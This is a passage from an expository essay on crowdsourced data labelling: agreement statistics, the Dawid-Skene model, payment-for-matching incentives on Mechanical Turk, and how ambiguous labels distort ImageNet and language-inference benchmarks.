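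None of these corrections can distinguish a different reading from a mistake. Two workers picked at random from the museum pool agree on every clear picture and on 52 percent of the statues (0.6² + 0.4²), so Pₒ is 0.808. Workers say "yes" 54 percent of the time overall, so Pₑ is 0.503 (0.54² + 0.46²). Fleiss' kappa is then about 0.61. This barely counts as "substantial" agreement on a scale that many researchers use, though James notes that not everyone accepts its thresholds. The requester could easily conclude from this score that the workers are a little careless, even though they have made no mistakes.

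Calculating kappa for each pair of workers would reveal the B readers as a group who agree perfectly with one another, which a single score for the whole job doesn't show. Two workers with the same reading have a kappa of 1, while an A reader and a B reader have a kappa of 0.31. A random clicker has a kappa of about 0 with everybody.

Chance-corrected scores also depend on how common each label is, as Walter and Irwig explain in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (1988), a review of medical classification. Suppose two workers share a reading and each mislabels 2 percent of pictures. If half the pictures contain people, their kappa is 0.92. If only 1 percent do, it is 0.32, although the workers are just as careful. A requester who applies the same cutoff to both jobs will reject good workers on the second.

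Walter and Irwig also warned that observers who rarely agree with the majority are not necessarily less accurate and "may be using different criteria".

### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote gives careful and careless workers the same weight. Careful workers should count for more, but the requester can't identify them without the true labels, which the vote is meant to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate the true labels and each worker's error rates together. They were studying errors in patient records, and their data included five anaesthetists' ratings of how fit the same patients were for surgery.

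The input is each worker's answers to the items they labelled. The output is a probability for each possible label of each item, and a set of error rates for each worker. With only two labels, each worker j has two rates. The rate αⱼ is the chance that the worker says "yes" to a picture that truly contains a person, and βⱼ is the chance that the worker says "no" to a picture that doesn't. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if worker j said "yes" to picture i and 0 if "no", let μᵢ be the current estimate of the probability that picture i contains a person, and let p be the share of pictures that contain one.

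The calculation can start from the votes, with μᵢ as the share of "yes" answers to picture i. It then repeats two steps until the numbers stop changing. The first step estimates the workers' rates from the current labels, summing over the pictures that each worker labelled:

αⱼ = Σᵢ μᵢyᵢⱼ / Σᵢ μᵢ

βⱼ = Σᵢ (1 − μᵢ)(1 − yᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ (1 − μᵢ)

p = the average of μᵢ over all the pictures

The second step estimates the labels from those rates:

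μᵢ = p·aᵢ / (p·aᵢ + (1 − p)·bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the probability of getting this set of answers if the picture contains a person. It is the product of αⱼ for every worker who said "yes" and 1 − αⱼ for every worker who said "no". The probability of the same answers if the picture contains nobody is bᵢ, the product of βⱼ for every "no" and 1 − βⱼ for every "yes". *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) uses these equations but also lets p vary with the features of each picture. With more than two labels, each worker has a table of rates, with one row for each true label and one column for each answer.

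One statue in the museum batch went to two A readers and three B readers. The majority label is "not a person", and the calculation starts with a 40 percent probability that the statue is a person. If the workers have labelled enough pictures for the averages to hold, the first step gives A readers an α of 1 and a β of 0.70, and B readers an α of 0.61 and a β of 1. Both groups look imperfect, but the A readers come out slightly better because they have been in the majority more often. With these rates, the statue's probability rises to 44 percent. After another round it is 80 percent, and it ends up close to 100.

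The same happens to the 99 percent of statues that at least one A reader labelled. The model therefore removes the mixture of rules that the majority vote left in the dataset. The resulting labels are almost perfect for a requester who wanted A, but one who wanted B would have been better off with the majority vote, which got 13 statues right. The calculation doesn't reflect the requester's purpose unless the requester adds gold answers, and these would have to include statues to make any difference.

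The batch contains about 70 persons according to the final labels (the 30 living people and the 40 statues). A B reader said "yes" to 30 of them, so the model estimates that this worker detects only 43 percent of persons. The worker's other rate is 100 percent, because B readers never say "yes" to an empty picture. But a requester who sees the 43 percent estimate will probably not want to keep the worker.

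The 43 percent is a correct average, but it doesn't describe how the worker labels either kind of picture. A B reader says "yes" to every living person and to no statues. The model can't represent this difference because it has one rate for all pictures whose true label is "person". It would need separate rates for living people and statues, but "statue" isn't one of the labels. If the worker labels another thousand pictures, the estimate will stay near 43 percent and only become more precise. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in medicine. They assume that a radiologist performs equally well on all kinds of cases, but they say in a footnote that this isn't entirely true, since some radiologists are especially good at spotting particular kinds of lesion.

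The model also assumes that workers answer independently once the true label is fixed. If two B readers each missed 57 percent of persons independently, they would both miss the same one about a third of the time (0.57²). In fact they both miss it 57 percent of the time, because they miss the same statues. The model counts their answers as separate evidence, although they come from one shared decision about what "person" means. The A readers' answers have the same problem, which is part of why the model assigns such a high probability to a statue being a person.

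Letting some items be harder than others doesn't solve this. Jin and colleagues describe the GLAD model, in which the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−e/exp(d))), where e is the worker's ability and d is the item's difficulty. For any worker with positive ability, this chance is above one half, however difficult the item. By A's standard, a B reader is wrong about every statue and right about everything else, and no values of e and d produce that pattern.

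Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the worker, and passing lapses such as tiredness. When they assume one true label for everyone, they add the three together. A second reading doesn't fit any of the three well. If statues were just difficult, A readers would struggle with them too. A stable tendency to say "no" would also affect the pictures of living people, and a lapse wouldn't happen again at the next statue. The paper also has a version in which the true label can differ from worker to worker. That version belongs with the statistical models that allow several readings.

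In some real cases, nobody can say which explanation is right. Walter and Irwig applied a model with the same independence assumption to three radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The radiologists were looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Walter and Irwig estimated that the first and third radiologists missed about a quarter of the true cases and that the second missed 36 percent. The second also had a false alarm rate of 3.5 percent, against about 1 percent for each of the others. They concluded that the second radiologist was either less accurate or using a different diagnostic strategy, but added that the results would also fit if the other two had tended to make the same errors. The gap in missed cases may also be due to chance, since the standard errors were between 11 and 17 percentage points.

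Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, ran the Dawid-Skene model on two datasets in which many people had rated the same content as safe or unsafe. In the more complete dataset, where more than 100 people had rated each item, the model assigned its chosen label a probability above 99 percent for 98 percent of the items, although the raters often disagreed. Across the two datasets, it estimated that raters recognised safe items only 50 to 61 percent of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. Kohli argues that the model treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

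That seems likely, but the test can't prove it. Kohli compared the model's output with the raw spread of votes, and someone who believes that each item really is either safe or unsafe has no reason to want the model to reproduce that spread. People's values also affect what they consider safe, so the disagreement probably didn't all come from different readings of the task.

When four or more people label every item, researchers can test the independence assumption by comparing how often each combination of answers occurs with how often the model predicts it. Walter and Irwig warn that this test may miss real violations. If everyone shares the same unwanted reading, there is no disagreement to detect. Similarly, for pictures on which the crowd was confidently wrong, Salk and colleagues find it hard to see how any method that uses only the volunteers' answers could have recovered the right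 label.

### What the checks do well

These checks are very effective against people who don't do the work. Someone who clicks at random on 20 yes-or-no gold questions has a 0.6 percent chance of getting at least 80 percent right. In the museum batch, a random clicker would match the majority on about 57 percent of pictures, well below the B readers' 81 percent. A 70 percent cutoff would therefore catch nearly all the random clickers among workers who had labelled the whole batch, and keep nearly all the careful workers of both kinds. The 85 percent cutoff causes trouble because it requires more agreement than the task description can produce. But a requester can't know the right cutoff in advance, because it depends on how many borderline items there are.

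A requester who looks at both of a worker's rates in the Dawid-Skene model can also tell a B reader from a random clicker. The clicker says "yes" half the time whatever the picture shows, so both rates are about 50 percent and the clicker's answers have almost no influence on the labels. The B reader's rates are 43 and 100 percent. Overall accuracy hides much of this difference, because it is 60 percent for the B reader and about 50 percent for the clicker.

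When workers disagree only because some make mistakes, the Dawid-Skene model can be much better than a majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with 12 workers of varying accuracy, two of them adversarial. In one version, the workers missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three answers per item, the majority vote recovered 79.4 percent of the true labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1 percent. When the researchers replaced the two adversarial workers with mediocre ones and removed the imbalance between the two kinds of error, the figures were 85.4 and 88.7 percent. The simulation gave every item one true label, so these results show what the model can do when its main assumption holds.

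A requester can make that assumption much more reasonable by stating the rule. If the description says "Statues, drawings and posters do not count as people", B is the only reading left. Gold questions with statues then test whether workers have read and applied the instructions, and it is fair to mark down someone who says "yes". The majority may still be wrong if many people skip that line, so the gold answers should take priority over the vote. If the requester adds the line halfway through the job, the new gold questions are fair only for answers given after workers have seen it.

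## What workers do when only the expected reading is paid

In the museum batch, every worker answered according to their own reading, even when that made them fail a check. Workers who keep losing money this way can instead give whatever answer they expect the requester to pay for, while still believing that a statue is not a person.

Suppose the requester pays 10 cents when a worker's answer matches that of another worker picked at random, and nothing when it doesn't. A worker with reading B sees the bronze general and expects 60 percent of the others to say "yes". By that estimate, saying "yes" earns 6 cents on average, while saying "no", which the worker believes is correct, earns 4 cents, a third less.

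Each time a B reader switches to the expected answer, the remaining B readers become less likely to be paid for an honest "no", because there are fewer answers for it to match. The table shows this effect in a large crowd where 40 percent of workers hold reading B.

| B readers who now say "yes" | Crowd saying "yes" to a statue | Average pay for "yes" | Average pay for "no" | Chance that two workers agree |
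|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 6 cents | 4 cents | 52% |
| A quarter | 70% | 7 cents | 3 cents | 58% |
| Half | 80% | 8 cents | 2 cents | 68% |
| Three quarters | 90% | 9 cents | 1 cent | 82% |
| All | 100% | 10 cents | 0 cents | 100% |

In the last row, 40 percent of the crowd still think a statue is not a person, but nobody says so. Fleiss' kappa for the whole batch has risen from 0.61 to 1. The correction for chance doesn't reveal the change, because everyone still answers "no" for the 30 pictures with nobody in them.

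The requester would see the same scores if they had explained the rule properly or if all the B readers had quit. Higher agreement also doesn't mean the labels are better. When workers answered honestly, a majority vote labelled about 27 of the 40 statues as people. Now it labels all 40 as people, so the team with the braking system has a worse dataset despite perfect agreement. To find out what happened, the requester could pay workers a flat fee to look at a few statues and say what they think counts as a person.

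Workers' answers depend on what they believe about each other. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) gives the general rule that the reward a worker expects for an answer depends on how likely they think the other worker is to give the same one. Honesty pays best only for workers who think their own answer is the most likely. A B reader who has never imagined that anyone would count a statue expects to match nearly everybody by saying "no", and will probably keep saying it until the payments are lower than expected. B readers have a reason to lie only once they notice that the question has two readings.

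Requesters on Mechanical Turk could automate a very similar rule. *Operating an employer reputation system* (Silberman and Irani, 2016) describes a workflow in which two workers label a photograph and the requester's software pays both if they agree. If they disagree, a third worker labels it, and the software pays only the majority. One of the first two workers who answers "yes" to a statue is paid with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and one who answers "no" with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. At 10 cents an answer, the expected payment is 8.4 cents for "yes" and 6.4 cents for "no", so a worker who honestly answers "no" still loses 2 cents on average and is rejected 36 percent of the time instead of 16 percent.

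### What payment for matching can elicit

Researchers call a rule that rewards people for giving the same answer "output agreement". Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, worked out what a requester can learn from it. One of their examples is an online game in which two players separately type words for the same picture and score when their words match. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player may not know what a woodcock is.

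In the model, two people answer the same question without communicating. Each has some private information. They start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible situation is. Each knows which situations the other can tell apart, but not what the other has observed. Both want to earn as much as possible, and they are paid less the further apart their answers are.

A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Waggoner and Chen prove that, for any question, there is an equilibrium in which both people give the answer that would be correct given only their common knowledge. In an equilibrium, neither person can gain by changing their answer alone, and in this one, either would lose by doing so. "Bird" can be such an answer if both people can always tell birds from other animals and each knows this about the other, but "woodcock"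 can't be if one of them has never heard of woodcocks.

Two workers looking at the bronze general both know that he is made of bronze, and each knows that the other can see it, but neither knows which reading the other has. If they answer only from common knowledge, their answers can't depend on their own readings, so A and B readers have to answer alike. This does no harm on the football stand or the empty beach, but on the statues it removes the disagreement that would have shown the requester that the description has two readings.

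The theorem doesn't mean that people will settle on this equilibrium, or that it favours the requester's reading. If everybody said "no" to statues, a worker who said "yes" would earn nothing, so that would be an equilibrium too. Waggoner and Chen also show that when two players are asked which of two outcomes is more likely, and try to reason their way to each other's best answer, both may report the one they know is almost certainly false.

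Changing the payment formula doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Waggoner and Chen prove that when answers can't be verified, no payment rule can elicit more than common knowledge for every possible pattern of private information. A rule that does better has to rely on assumptions about how different people's information is related. Equilibria in which the answers contain no information, such as everyone saying "yes" to every picture, are also virtually impossible to rule out.

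Workers also have a reason to shift their answers when their impressions are a matter of degree. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, consider graders who must call an essay "high" or "low" and earn money for matching another grader. In their example, the average impression of an essay is 0, and the teacher asks for "high" if the grader's impression is above 0.1. A grader whose impression is 0.11 should say "high". But part of that impression is noise particular to that grader, so another grader's impression of the same essay is likely to be slightly closer to the average. The chance that it is also above 0.1 is only about 48 percent, so "low" is more likely to match.

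Once the graders just above 0.1 start saying "low", the line between the two answers moves up, say to 0.13. Graders just above the new line now have the same problem, and the line keeps rising until everyone calls every essay "low". Frongillo and colleagues call this "blind agreement". The line stays put only if it starts exactly at the average.

This is a mathematical result, not an experimental one. At 10 cents a match, the grader at 0.11 would lose less than half a cent by being honest, and many people wouldn't notice or care. The drift also happens only if graders learn how the others are answering. A B reader looking at a statue would lose 2 cents out of 6, which is much easier to notice.

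### What happened on Mechanical Turk

There is good evidence that requesters created this incentive in practice. *The cultural work of microwork* (Irani, 2015) draws on four years of taking part in and observing the industry, including helping to run a website for Mechanical Turk workers, attending three crowdsourcing conferences and interviewing several executives. For questions with a supposedly factual answer, accuracy meant "the most plural judgment", in the words of Peter Cohen, then a director at Amazon Web Services. Requesters usually took the most common answer as the most accurate, put it in their database and rewarded workers accordingly.

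Requesters couldn't treat surveys and matters of taste that way, so they tried to work out who was answering in good faith. Most of their methods were essentially gold questions. One requester Irani interviewed had workers play a digital version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, and found that it predicted their accuracy slightly better than Amazon's approval rate did. At one meetup, young engineers who needed workers for marketing experiments joked that they would assume anyone who correctly answered a question about cricket was probably in India and block them, so a worker who knew the game would have had to answer wrong to keep the job.

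The fieldwork is better evidence about requesters than about how workers responded, since the formal interviews were with executives. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed 1,092 comments by 391 American workers about Mechanical Turk's terms. (A HIT, or "human intelligence task", was Amazon's name for a single task.) Rejection came up in 437 comments, or 40 percent, a share that is high partly because two of the eight discussion topics were about rejection. On the other six topics, the share was 18 percent.

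Many of the workers thought rejection was fair when someone hadn't read the instructions or was trying to cheat. The workers complained about unclear standards and about requesters who gave no useful reason or never replied. One asked how people who had genuinely tried could know what to correct next time. A B reader whose statue was rejected would have the same question, and a requester who answered it would also learn about the second reading.

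The comments describe several ways of avoiding rejection. Workers avoided unfamiliar requesters and chose short, concrete tasks with obvious standards. One used a character counter to write 50 characters more than the minimum. Another said that many workers spent much of their time on "research into avoiding unfair rejections". None of these workers describes giving an answer they thought was wrong, but skipping unclear tasks can also remove a reading from the data. If workers who notice that a description is ambiguous leave, those who remain will tend to be the ones who thought its meaning was obvious or who were willing to guess.

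*Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (Kummerfeld, 2021) reports how many workers finished two Mechanical Turk tasks and how many opened but returned them. For a familiar task, rating the sentiment of short texts, 224 workers finished and 30 returned it. For an unusual task with a new interface, finding every mention of two particular entities in a document, 216 finished and 657 returned it. The groups that did best on the unusual task also had the most people who returned it, which Kummerfeld takes as a sign that workers were selecting themselves out. But fear of rejection may not have been the main reason, since the unusual task also turned out to pay much less per hour and Mechanical Turk didn't penalise people for returning a task.

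### The cost of a low approval rate

Kummerfeld mainly studied what workers had to do before they could get decent pay. Many requesters accepted only workers with a minimum number of approved tasks, commonly 5,000 or more. Tasks with such a minimum paid a median of $4.14 an hour, compared with $2.54 for the platform as a whole. New workers therefore had to complete thousands of worse-paid tasks first, and an experienced worker on one forum advised them to "concentrate on approval milestones rather than $$$".

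The study estimates that workers need 2.25 months to reach 5,000 approvals, based on the median of figures that workers gave in several Reddit threads. Individual reports ranged from a month to a year. The abstract calls the 2.25 months full-time effort, but the calculation assumes 20 hours a week, which makes just under 200 hours in total, or about five full-time weeks. People who post about their progress may also not be typical. In one post, a worker celebrates earning over $1,100 in the same month as reaching 5,000 approvals. The estimate is precise enough to show that qualifying took weeks of work, but not much more.

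Requesters could also require a minimum approval rate, which every rejection lowers. Suppose a newcomer with reading B labels the museum batch as their first 100 tasks, always as one of the first two workers in the workflow with a tie-breaker. They would get about 14 rejections if they answered honestly and about six if they said "yes" to every statue. If later requesters insist on an approval rate of 99 percent, the honest worker needs about 1,300 further approvals in a row to reach it. At Kummerfeld's average of 140 seconds a task, that takes about 50 hours, compared with about 20 hours for the worker who always said "yes".

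The 2 cents per statue hardly matter compared with those 30 extra hours. Rejections harm an established worker much less, since 14 of them on top of 5,000 approvals leave the approval rate at 99.7 percent. Workers are therefore under the most pressure to guess the expected answer when they are new and know least about what requesters expect. The museum batch is an extreme case, though. In the first photograph job, only 300 of the 100,000 pictures showed statues, so most workers would hardly notice the difference.

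### Do workers suppress their own judgment?

Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) say in *The Consensus Trap* that requesters manufacture consensus by refusing to pay for dissent, which forces workers to put the requester's values ahead of their own judgment. The paper reviews 346 publications from 2020 to 2025, selected from 30,897, but it makes this claim in the introduction, before any of the review's findings, and cites only two sources for it. One is Irani's article, which predates the review's date range and mostly provides evidence about what requesters paid for. The other is the study of hate speech in tweets that interviewed nine Mechanical Turk workers.

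Munir and colleagues make a similar claim in their findings, writing that in the Global South, the threat of non-payment makes workers suppress their "own cultural truths" and guess what the requester wants. They cite Miceli and Posada on data work in Latin America and two papers on India, by Varanasi and others and by Wang and others. All three are qualitative studies that rely heavily on interviews. Interviews are a good way to learn that people guess what the requester wants, and why, but they can't establish how often this happens or how many labels it changes.

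The review also cites measurements, but they don't isolate the effect of payment. A study by Wallace and others found that unpaid volunteers were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on specialised material. Munir and colleagues attribute this first to motivation, since volunteers don't work under the threat of non-payment, and later to the volunteers' direct experience of the subject. If the volunteers knew more to begin with, the comparison doesn't show what effect the threat of non-payment has.

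A direct test would give comparable workers the same borderline items, pay one group for matching the expected reading and the other a flat fee, and compare the answers. Interviews with both groups would show whether the payment rule had changed how workers read the items or only how they answered. Cropland Capture had no second group on a different scoring rule, so its results can't show whether the points pushed volunteers towards "no".

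It seems very likely that some workers give answers they don't believe so that they get paid. Workers in several countries describe responding to this incentive. It is much less certain how much of the agreement in a typical dataset comes from this.

### Why requesters want to keep the right to refuse

Silberman and Irani are critical of Mechanical Turk, but they say the power to reject work seems to have been fairly effective at discouraging people from submitting rubbish. Careful workers benefit from that too. Silberman and Irani quote Panos Ipeirotis, who studied the marketplace and argued in 2010 that if requesters can't tell good workers from bad ones in advance, they will offer a price that suits the average. Good workers then leave because the price is too low, the average gets worse, and requesters lower the price again.

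Approval rates also helped requesters find good workers. On the task of finding mentions in a document, Kummerfeld counted a score of at least 80 percent against an existing answer key as a good effort. Fewer than a quarter of workers with approval rates below 99 percent met that standard. In a follow-up limited to workers with rates of 99 percent or more and at least 1,000 approvals, 60 of 92 did. Some of the low scorers may have read the task differently, but this seems unlikely to explain most of such a large gap, particularly as Kummerfeld had refined the instructions over several trial rounds.

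Investigating individual complaints can cost more than the work itself. One requester told Silberman and Irani that the time spent looking at a worker's email "costs more than what you paid them". Suppose workers dispute 1 percent of the answers in the job with 500,000 answers at two cents each. Reading the 5,000 complaints at a minute apiece takes 83 hours, while paying for all 5,000 answers costs $100. The requester therefore has good reason to pay for the disputed answers of anyone who did well on the clear pictures, rather than argue over every statue. The requester can still refuse to pay people who failed the clear pictures, so random clickers gain little.

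Requesters also have the right to decide what they are buying, even if a worker prefers the broad reading. But that right is a much weaker reason to withhold pay if the requester never told the worker about the rule. On Mechanical Turk, requesters could even keep and use work they had rejected.

### What a worker can do about a rejection

Requesters on Mechanical Turk had to give a reason for each rejection, but the site only checked that the box wasn't empty, so some entered "X" or a full stop. Amazon stayed out of disputes and typically answered workers' complaints with a form reply, according to Silberman and Irani.

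Workers could at least warn each other about requesters. In 2008, Silberman and Irani designed Turkopticon, a website and browser extension where workers rated requesters on pay, speed of payment, communication and the fairness of their evaluations. By January 2016, users had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. Economists found in 2014 that requesters with good ratings paid about 40 percent more per hour than those with neutral or bad ones, and attracted workers almost twice as fast as those with bad ones. A reputation for unfair rejections could therefore make it harder for a requester to get work done. But a review couldn't reverse a rejection, and a requester could open a new account to escape a bad record. The site also had trouble with harassment and bitter arguments about how to review properly.

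Complaints work best when the requester can see that many people have the same problem. McInnis and colleagues learned this when they accidentally put a bug in their own task. Within minutes, 36 workers had emailed them and their Turkopticon ratings had fallen sharply. They withdrew the task and answered everyone, and by the end of the day their ratings were higher than before. One worker in their study suggested an appeal button that would alert the requester when many people pressed it. For the museum batch, such a button could show a cluster of appeals about statues, which would be hard to explain as carelessness. The researchers also suggest letting workers repair rejected work, so that a B reader could apply the rule once the requester had explained it.

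Some platforms that are still open, such as Toloka, have formal appeals. Workers in the European Union can also use the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026. If a platform uses an automated system to refuse payment for work, or to support that decision, it must give the worker its reasons in writing. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. The directive covers work done entirely online as well as deliveries and taxi rides. It applies to platforms based anywhere, but only for work done in the EU, so it doesn't cover a data worker in Nairobi.

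The directive puts these duties on platforms, which may make it less useful for labelling. On an open marketplace, the requester's software may compare the answers and refuse the payment, and the platform could argue that it didn't make the decision. Even a full review may not help a worker who read the task in a second way. A reviewer who only compares the worker's "yes" with the "no" in the answer key will uphold the refusal. To overturn it, the reviewer has to read the task description and ask whether it ruled out counting a statue.

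## What happens to training data and benchmarks

A worker who wins an appeal gets paid, but the label in the dataset may stay the same. People who later use the dataset to train or test an AI system normally see only that label, so they can't tell that workers read the task in two ways.

Suppose a team trains a model on the museum batch after a filter has removed the B readers. Every statue is labelled "person", so the model learns to label statues as people. If the team tests it on other pictures labelled by the same workers, it will score well, and the team will have no reason to suspect that a braking system needs a model that doesn't label statues as people.

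If the labels come from majority votes instead, the 27 statues labelled as people look no different from the other 13. The model therefore does best by calling every statue a person, which matches 68 percent of the labels. A large enough model can also memorise each statue's label, but that won't help it label a new statue.

The same labels can serve as a benchmark, a fixed set of test items on which researchers compare models. On the mixed labels, a model that follows A perfectly scores 87 percent, and one that follows B perfectly scores 73 percent. Even if the model that follows A got 10 of the 60 clear pictures wrong, it would score 77 percent and still rank higher.

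All of this would happen even if the requester paid every worker in full, because it results from how the requester combined the answers. Payment affects the data further only if it changes how workers answer or which workers stay.

### Learning the labels instead of the concept

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers have used it to test image recognition for more than a decade. Its builders searched the internet for each class name and asked workers whether the pictures they found showed it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the workers confirmed or rejected one proposed label and never chose among all the labels that might apply. For a photograph of a cluttered desk, a worker could correctly say "yes" to either "desktop computer" or "monitor", but whichever term had been used to find the photograph became the only correct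 answer.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the 50,000 test photographs. Several models generated candidate labels for each picture, and five workers judged whether each candidate was right, except where all the models' labels matched the original. By the new labels, 87 percent of the "desktop computer" pictures also contained a monitor and 78 percent a keyboard. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the original label about 30 percent of the time, but two leading models matched it 71 percent of the time.

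Those models had apparently learned which of several correct answers ImageNet would count. Some of this may be a reasonable preference for the main object in the picture, which a random choice among the correct answers would ignore. But Beyer and colleagues found the same pattern in many other classes and attribute it to the labelling procedure. Their own labels have a weakness too, because they combined the workers' answers with the Dawid-Skene model, which can treat a minority reading as an error.

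Six years later, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained labellers relabel the same 50,000 photographs from scratch. About 12 percent of the photographs had a wrong original label, including the 3.8 percent that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. For another 31 percent, the original label was right, but at least one other correct answer had been discarded. Discarded answers were therefore about two and a half times as common as wrong labels, although many of the pictures in that 31 percent simply show several objects.

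Models also learn wrong labels if the errors are systematic. On 4,150 pictures, the original label was wrong and another class was right. Judging by the scores that Volkov and colleagues report, EVA-02, the most accurate model they tested, gave the original wrong label on at least 1,300 of these. Random labelling errors couldn't explain that, because a model can't predict a random error on a picture it has never seen.

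The labellers also kept asking questions like the one about the bronze general, such as whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The researchers had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, based on earlier studies of ImageNet, but they had to revise the rules repeatedly. They eventually tagged such pictures as "rendition" or "reflection" so that anyone using the data can examine them separately. Every model they tested did worse on renditions, but these made up only about 1.3 percent of the pictures with a single correct label, so a disagreement about toys and drawings would barely change a model's overall score.

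It isn't always possible to tell whether a label is wrong or one of several defensible ones. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding bad labels in medical images, three experts judged which labels in a sample of 400 were errors, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.42.

### When the labels follow no single rule

ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Two photographs of the same computer can have different labels because the dataset's builders found them with different search terms. A model trained on these labels for long enough can memorise them, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes one class in each pair from the other.

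Beyer and colleagues tested the effect of longer training. A standard model reached 76.9 percent accuracy after 270 passes through the training pictures but fell to 75.9 percent after 900. They then removed the pictures whose labels conflicted with another model's predictions, about 10 percent of the total, and let the model give more than one answer. With those changes, it reached 78.5 percent after 900 passes. Accuracy measured against the new labels also rose, from 81.6 to 84.1 percent. Inconsistent labels probably caused some of the original decline, but the experiment can't show how much came from plain errors and how much from defensible second answers, because the filter would have removed both.

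Second readings are easier to see in language data. In natural language inference, a worker decides whether one sentence follows from another. If a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water, she is outdoors, but she may or may not have brown hair. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked 50 Mechanical Turk workers about each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets. The workers used a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true. The researchers kept the instructions short to learn what people infer when nobody tells them how.

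The researchers then checked whether the answers formed one group or several. If workers all have the same answer in mind and differ only through mistakes, their answers should form a single peak, perhaps a wide one. For each pair, the researchers fitted one curve with a single peak and another that could have more, then tested both on ten answers they had held back. Twenty percent of the pairs had a substantial second group of answers, and across the whole set, the curves that could have more than one peak predicted the held-back answers better. For example, workers disagreed about whether something must be true because a person "confessed" it.

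Giving workers more context did not reduce their disagreement here, though it might have helped with the extract about Pianelli. In a smaller experiment, the variance of the answers rose from 0.34 with single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with whole paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory because longer texts also take more effort to read.

The label in a published dataset could therefore depend on who happened to answer. The original labels matched the majority of the new workers on only 65 to 79 percent of pairs across the datasets. BERT, then a leading language model, had been trained on the original labels. Its score fell on four of the five datasets when it was measured against the new majority instead. On pairs from MNLI, for example, it fell from 82 to 69 percent. These figures are rough, because each is based on 100 pairs and the researchers had to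 choose where on the slider "maybe" became "yes". Some of the original labels were presumably also mistakes.

Even on pairs where BERT's prediction matched both sets of labels, its probabilities poorly reflected how much people disagreed. It gave one label nearly all the probability on some pairs that split the workers, and divided the probability between labels on others where the workers agreed. Its training data had only one label per pair, so it contained no information about which pairs people disagreed on.

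The researchers also used two of the usual checks, accepting only workers with an approval rate of at least 98 percent and removing 14 people whose answers correlated poorly with everyone else's. Either check could have removed people with minority readings along with careless workers, so the 20 percent figure may be too low. All the workers were in five English-speaking countries, and people elsewhere might divide differently. The study is good evidence of lasting disagreement, but it doesn't test whether paying people to agree would have changed their answers or made the model worse.

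The finding about people agrees with the 2026 study of linked passages by Yung and colleagues, who traced more disagreement to ambiguity than to error. The finding about BERT is a result for one model from 2019 and may not apply to current models.

### When a benchmark accepts only one answer

A benchmark with too few accepted answers makes every model look worse, but it changes the ranking only if it lowers some models' scores more than others'. Beyer and colleagues found little sign of that when they scored 30 models by the new ImageNet labels, as only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places. But the gaps at the top shrank. The best single model led the next by 0.83 percentage points on the original labels and by 0.01 on the new ones. Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point on the original labels corresponded to about 0.86 extra points on the new ones, compared with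 0.51 among the stronger half.

The results from 2026 change this account, because researchers now compare models trained in very different ways. Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 pictures with at least one valid label. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Score by original labels | Score by new labels | Rank among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 1st, unchanged |
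| EffNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 3rd to 5th |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 5th to 7th |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8% | 88.4% | 6th to 4th |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 8th, unchanged |

Models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained the least, as one would expect if they had already learned which answers ImageNet counts as correct. General models that can discuss pictures, such as GPT-5.4, gained five or six points. Corrections to wrong labels can explain at most 3.8 of GPT-5.4's 5.1 points, so at least 1.3 points must come from accepting a second defensible answer.

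The new ranking calls for caution. Only 1.3 points separate the models now in third and seventh place. The labellers saw suggestions from other AI models as they worked, and the researchers acknowledge that these may have influenced the labellers' decisions, perhaps towards answers that similar models also give. A different team might also have written different rules. All seven labellers were European, and the researchers mention the abaya as an object outside the labellers' experience.

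Labels for toxic comments leave much more room for argument. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, asked how well a model could do if they compared its decisions with each person's stable opinion instead of the majority label. A stable opinion here is the answer someone would give most often if asked about the same comment many times. To find it, the researchers estimate how often people slip. If a person gives an answer other than their usual one with probability p, two of their answers to the same yes-or-no question will differ with probability r:

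r = 2p(1 − p), so p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

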